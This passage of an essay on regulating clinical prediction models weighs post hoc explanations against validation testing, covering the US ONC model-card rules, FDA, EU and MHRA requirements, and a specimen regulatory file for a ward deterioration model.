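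Two of the cases they saw show why a regulator might take this view. The neural network classed two people as high risk with 97% confidence each, and LIME explained both predictions with medically sensible features, such as age over 75. Only one prediction was right. Two cases can't show whether 97% is too high, but across all the cases, only 43% of the people the network flagged had had a heart attack.

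The global explanations were more useful to a reviewer. In the logistic regression, a feature called "angina heart attack" multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 53, while the next strongest feature multiplied them by about four. A reviewer who sees a gap that large should ask whether the feature partly records the event the model is supposed to predict. Living in the north-east of England was also among the top five features, which raises doubts about how well the model would perform elsewhere.

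The three models ranked the features differently, and the regulators took this as a reason to compare several models before choosing one. That is sensible, but Caraker and colleagues found that a ranking can also change when a developer retrains the same model. A regulator therefore needs to know how much of the difference between models could come from retraining alone.

A pilot study supported the regulators' concern about safe use. Eight clinicians from outside the group judged ten synthetic patients, first alone and then with the neural network's answer, its confidence and the explanations. Working alone, most clinicians were right about six patients, while the network was right about eight. They disagreed with the network about six patients and switched to its answer for five. Their accuracy improved overall, but they gave up a correct high-risk diagnosis because the network wrongly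 rated the patient low risk. The regulators saw this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. No clinicians saw the network's answers without explanations, so the pilot can't show whether the explanations contributed to the mistake.

### The argument for testing alone

If regulators care mostly about results across many cases, perhaps they don't need explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explainability in medical AI. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. Together, their argument has three premises:

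1. Post hoc explanations can't reliably show why a model gave one patient her score, or whether the score is right.
2. Medicine already relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons.
3. Testing can show that a system works without showing how.

They conclude that thorough validation should decide whether hospitals use a model, and that regulators should not insist on explanations.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that common attribution methods can fail to reveal how a model behaves on cases similar to a given patient's, and clinicians who saw heat maps from deliberately biased models mostly failed to notice the bias. But this evidence concerns explanations of single predictions by models that nobody can interpret. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that the same techniques may help developers and auditors look for problems in a model as a whole,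 and the British regulators wanted to use them in that way too.

To support the second premise, London cites aspirin, which doctors prescribed for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium, which stabilises mood for reasons that are still uncertain. A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo and found that they suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

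This is a good argument for testing, but it requires stronger evidence than most AI developers provide. That trial counted deaths among patients randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. Developers usually compare a model's predictions with old records, which doesn't show whether patients do better when staff see the predictions. Even the three large 2026 studies of Epic's sepsis model measured how well it predicted sepsis, not whether its alerts saved lives. A model can also be calibrated in one hospital and estimate twice the true risk in the next, whereas a drug is chemically the same in both. Anyone who wants regulators to treat models like drugs should therefore ask for randomised trials, repeated local checks and a system for reporting harm.

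### What a test can miss

The third premise is the weakest, because a model can pass a test for reasons that make it dangerous to use. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that one of the models, a readable list of rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment had saved many of them.

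Suppose 5% of such patients die with intensive care and 25% would die without it. A model that gives them a risk of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated and would pass an external test in any hospital that sends these patients to intensive care. If a hospital used the model to send home everyone with a risk below 0.10, five times as many patients with asthma would die. A randomised trial of that policy would reveal the error only after patients had died, whereas a doctor who read the rule would question it at once.

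The team decided the most accurate model in the pneumonia project, a neural network, was too risky to use. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they had no way to find out what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

Testing also takes a lot of patients. To measure the event rate among patients scored 0.30 to within three percentage points, a hospital needs about

0.30 × 0.70 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 900

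such patients. If a group makes up 5% of them, getting 900 from that group means waiting for 18,000 patients with that score. The count also starts again whenever the developer changes the model. No regulator can ask for a separate test of every combination of age, illness and treatment, so it needs some way to choose which ones to test.

### Replies from the defenders of explanation

In 2020, Julia Amann and colleagues examined explainability in medical AI from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives, and concluded that omitting it threatens the basic values of medical ethics. From the medical perspective, they argue that even a well-validated system is wrong about some patients, and that a doctor who disagrees with the system but sees only its output has little basis for deciding whether the system is right.

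The problem is real, but explanations solve it only if they help doctors tell right answers from wrong ones, and in most experiments they haven't. The argument does support showing the nurse which readings to check.

Amann and colleagues' technical argument is more useful to a regulator. They compare some models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching it. A model can likewise do well in a test by using something that happens to accompany the disease, such as the type of X-ray machine. A test might show that the model does worse in another hospital, but an explanation could help the developer find out why.

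Gwénolé Abgrall and colleagues argued for explainable AI in intensive care in 2024, because staff there have to make urgent decisions and communicate them clearly, and a doctor who doesn't understand a recommendation may not follow it. They also acknowledge that researchers haven't settled how to define or assess explainability. A regulator could therefore require every vendor to supply an explanation but would have no agreed standard for rejecting a bad one.

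Rudin rejects the choice between testing and explanation, because a readable model allows both. The British regulators took a similar view, preferring a simpler model if it performed about as well. In their own example, the simpler model, a logistic regression, performed worse. Of the people it flagged, 46% had had a heart attack, compared with 83% for the random forest, so it would have produced 37 more false alarms per 100 flags. But the data were synthetic, and logistic regression is a fairly crude readable model. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues built a more flexible readable model that was about as accurate as a random forest and still showed the effect of asthma on a graph that a doctor could read and correct.

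Testing can't replace an explanation of the whole model, because that explanation helps a regulator decide what to test, such as whether patients with asthma would still be at low risk if they went home. Only the test can show how many patients the problem affects. An explanation of a single prediction is part of the product and can itself cause harm, so the vendor should have to show that staff use it safely.

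### The American model card

The United States recently began requiring vendors to disclose this kind of information about whole models, but it is about to drop the requirement. The rule came from the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

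Under a rule called HTI-1, vendors had until the end of 2024 to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied with their record software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the policy, lists the main ones: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer had validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that vendors had to describe unsuitable uses and write in plain language. The list, which became known as the AI model card, covered provenance and testing but did not require vendors to explain individual predictions.

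ONC at first promoted the model card. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told clinicians to ask their managers and vendors to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, the office proposed to abolish the attributes. It finalised the rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026.

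The office set out its reasons in the proposed rule, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025):

- A January 2025 executive order told agencies to review AI rules linked to the previous administration's policy and remove those that conflicted with the new one.
- Vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. The office knew of no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at it.
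- The office had once predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from hospitals choosing better sepsis models, but had found no sign of them.
- The duty applied to vendors of certified software and not to the many other companies that sell similar tools.

The evidence for the second and third reasons is weak. The reports that clinicians ignored the model card came from the companies that had to pay for it. Hospitals had no duty to publish how often anyone opened it, and it had been available for less than a year when the office proposed to remove it. One year without visible savings is also little evidence against a ten-year forecast. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but it could equally justify extending the duty to other companies. The office conceded that it lacked the authority to treat all similar technologies alike.

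The reported savings also don't show what the model card cost. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. The office had originally proposed to remove 34 criteria and decided to keep 20 of them, but it didn't change its plan to drop the model card. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, welcomed the final rule and noted that it included several of the association's recommendations.

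ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), predicts that lower costs will bring in more vendors and give hospitals more choice. But more choice is less useful if hospitals can't compare what the vendors offer.

Most of the public comments opposed removing the model card, according to Nonalgorithmic. The California Attorney General (2026) objected in a letter that compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. Some commenters argued that the office had looked for the wrong readers, because the model card was mainly for the hospital teams that buy software, oversee it and investigate safety problems. AHIMA, an association of health-records professionals, likewise describes the attributes in *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* as a way for organisations to judge whether a tool is fair, valid and safe.

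This is the best objection to HTI-5. A nurse with a dozen alerts in a night has no use for 31 items of background, but a committee needs to read them only once before it buys the tool and again when the tool changes. The objection would be stronger if Nonalgorithmic gave examples of committees that rejected or changed a tool because of its model card.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to write all 31 attributes into their contracts. A large hospital group may well succeed, but a small hospital that depends on one vendor has little power to insist and is less able to run its own tests.

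ONC replies that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care. Many tools fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves only the discrimination rule. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. In 2024, ONC itself said the source attributes could help clinicians comply with it.

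### When the software is a medical device

In the US, an explanation can help determine whether the FDA reviews a product. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Vendors therefore have a reason to add explanations in the hope of avoiding review. Patients would be worse off if the explanation was persuasive but unfaithful, because nobody would have checked the explanation or the model.

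Deterioration scores can be medical devices, and the FDA has cleared eCARTv5 as one. In January 2025, the agency published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance on what developers of AI devices should submit. It covers much of what the ONC model card covered and includes a sample model card. In Europe, the AI Act sets similar duties for high-risk systems. Article 11 requires a technical file for regulators, and Article 13 requires instructions for the organisations that use the system.

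| | FDA draft guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where the training and test data came from, and how well they represent the intended patients | Where the training data came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them |
| Performance | Results overall and for subgroups, with their uncertainty | Accuracy and robustness and, where appropriate, results for specific groups |
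| Explanation | What goes into the model, what comes out and how to interpret it | The system's general logic and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output |
| After release | A plan for monitoring performance | A plan for monitoring performance |

Neither text requires a feature attribution for each prediction. The European column includes the words "where applicable", so a developer whose system doesn't explain its outputs may have nothing to describe there. The system must still be transparent enough for users to interpret its outputs. In a 2024 joint statement, the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada similarly said that developers should communicate a model's logic, but only "when available".

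The two articles don't apply yet. After the postponement in 2026, lenders' credit-scoring systems have to comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. A deterioration model sold in the European Union already has to meet the older Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence, technical documentation and surveillance after release.

The FDA (2026) has also published final guidance on human-factors information, the evidence manufacturers should submit about how people use a device and what mistakes they make with it. The guidance covers devices in general, and manufacturers should submit more information when the risk is higher. For an alert with an explanation, such evidence would address the British regulators' main worry. A manufacturer could give nurses a set of alerts, some of them wrong, and count how often the nurses acted on the wrong ones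 with and without the explanation.

In Britain, the MHRA treats AI as a medical device if its purpose is diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to collect information about their devices after release and to report serious incidents. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September, proposes a new framework for AI. It groups its recommendations under three aims: proportionate regulation throughout a product's life; responsibility shared across the health system; and trust, transparency and predictability.

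The commission's chairs, who are a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write that any technology "has to prove its worth", and ask for evidence of its benefits, safety and wider consequences. They also want regulators to consider how AI affects everyone, not only the majority. Calibration figures for each group of patients would provide part of that evidence. Sharing responsibility between developers and hospitals is also sensible, since the developer of a deterioration model doesn't know how many intensive care beds a hospital has, nor does the hospital know how the training data was cleaned.

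### A specimen file for the deterioration model

A regulator reviewing the ward's deterioration model would need a file that describes the model and doesn't mention the 71-year-old patient. The file could start with a calibration table. The table here covers scores close to 0.30, but a full file would cover the whole range and report the false alarms and missed cases at the threshold of 0.20. All the figures are invented.

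| Patients scored about 0.30 | Number | Deteriorated within 24 hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, all | 1,000 | 30% | 27–33% |
| First hospital, over 70 | 500 | 33% | 29–37% |
| First hospital, frail | 500 | 40% | 36–44% |
| First hospital, not frail | 500 | 20% | 17–24% |
| First hospital, on dialysis | 12 | 17% | 5–45% |
| Second hospital, all | 1,000 | 15% | 13–17% |

The table shows the score is about right for the first hospital as a whole but too low for frail patients. A regulator could ask the developer to add frailty to the model or warn staff about the problem. There were too few dialysis patients to judge the score for them, which is still worth knowing. The second hospital shouldn't use the model for alerts until someone has found out why its rate is half as high.

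The next part describes the data and the model:

> The model predicts whether an adult on a general ward will die there or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It was trained on 400,000 admissions to six hospitals between 2018 and 2023. Patients who had declined intensive care could count as deteriorating only if they died, so their scores may be too low. The software keeps using a lactate result for up to 24 hours. For each of the 97 features, a graph shows how the score changes with that feature's value. Three ward doctors reviewed the graphs and questioned two, which show that the score rises when a lactate result exists, whatever its value, and falls for patients with asthma. The developer has tested both patterns, and the results are attached.

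The pneumonia models are the reason for the doctors' review. It costs little compared with a trial, and it turns two odd patterns into questions the developer can test. The graphs are better for this than a list of the most important features, which would show that asthma matters but not that it lowers the score.

The nurse's alert lists readings to check, which the software picks using feature attributions, so the file also has to show whether the list works:

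> We put a typical typing error, such as a breathing rate of 42 instead of 24, into 200 past records that then produced an alert. The wrong reading was on the list in 150 of them. We also retrained the model 25 times. Breathing rate and lactate swapped places in 9 of the retrained models, so the alert doesn't rank the readings.

This tests the attributions for the job they do on the ward. The list missed a quarter of the errors in the test, and it can't help with an error that makes a sick patient look well, because no alert appears. A regulator should therefore not accept the list as a substitute for other checks on the data.

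The last part is the monitoring plan:

> Each new hospital runs the model without showing alerts until 900 patients have scored about 0.30, and compares their outcomes with their scores. It then counts outcomes every month. If 200 patients have this score in a month, about 60 should deteriorate, and the hospital investigates if fewer than 48 or more than 72 do. It also records which alerts staff rejected and what happened to those patients. The developer repeats all the tests before releasing a new version. The hospital's medical director can switch the alerts off.

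With these limits, chance alone would start an investigation in about one month in 20. If the true rate fell to 15%, as in the second hospital, the first monthly count would almost certainly reveal it. A fall to 25% would take about three months on average to notice. Tighter limits would catch it sooner but cause more false alarms, which would take investigators away from other work. The plan calls for an investigation rather than automatic recalibration because a low count could also mean that the alerts are preventing some of the events.

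The record of rejected alerts may be the most informative part of the plan. A US government pilot, in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments, shows how useful such records can be. In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, so they overturned more than half of the decisions not to approve. The vendors earn part of their pay from the money that refusals save, so they had little reason to look for such errors. The public learned of the figures only because the government had kept records and a campaign group sued to obtain them. A regulator should require the ward's monthly counts as a condition of approval and publish them.
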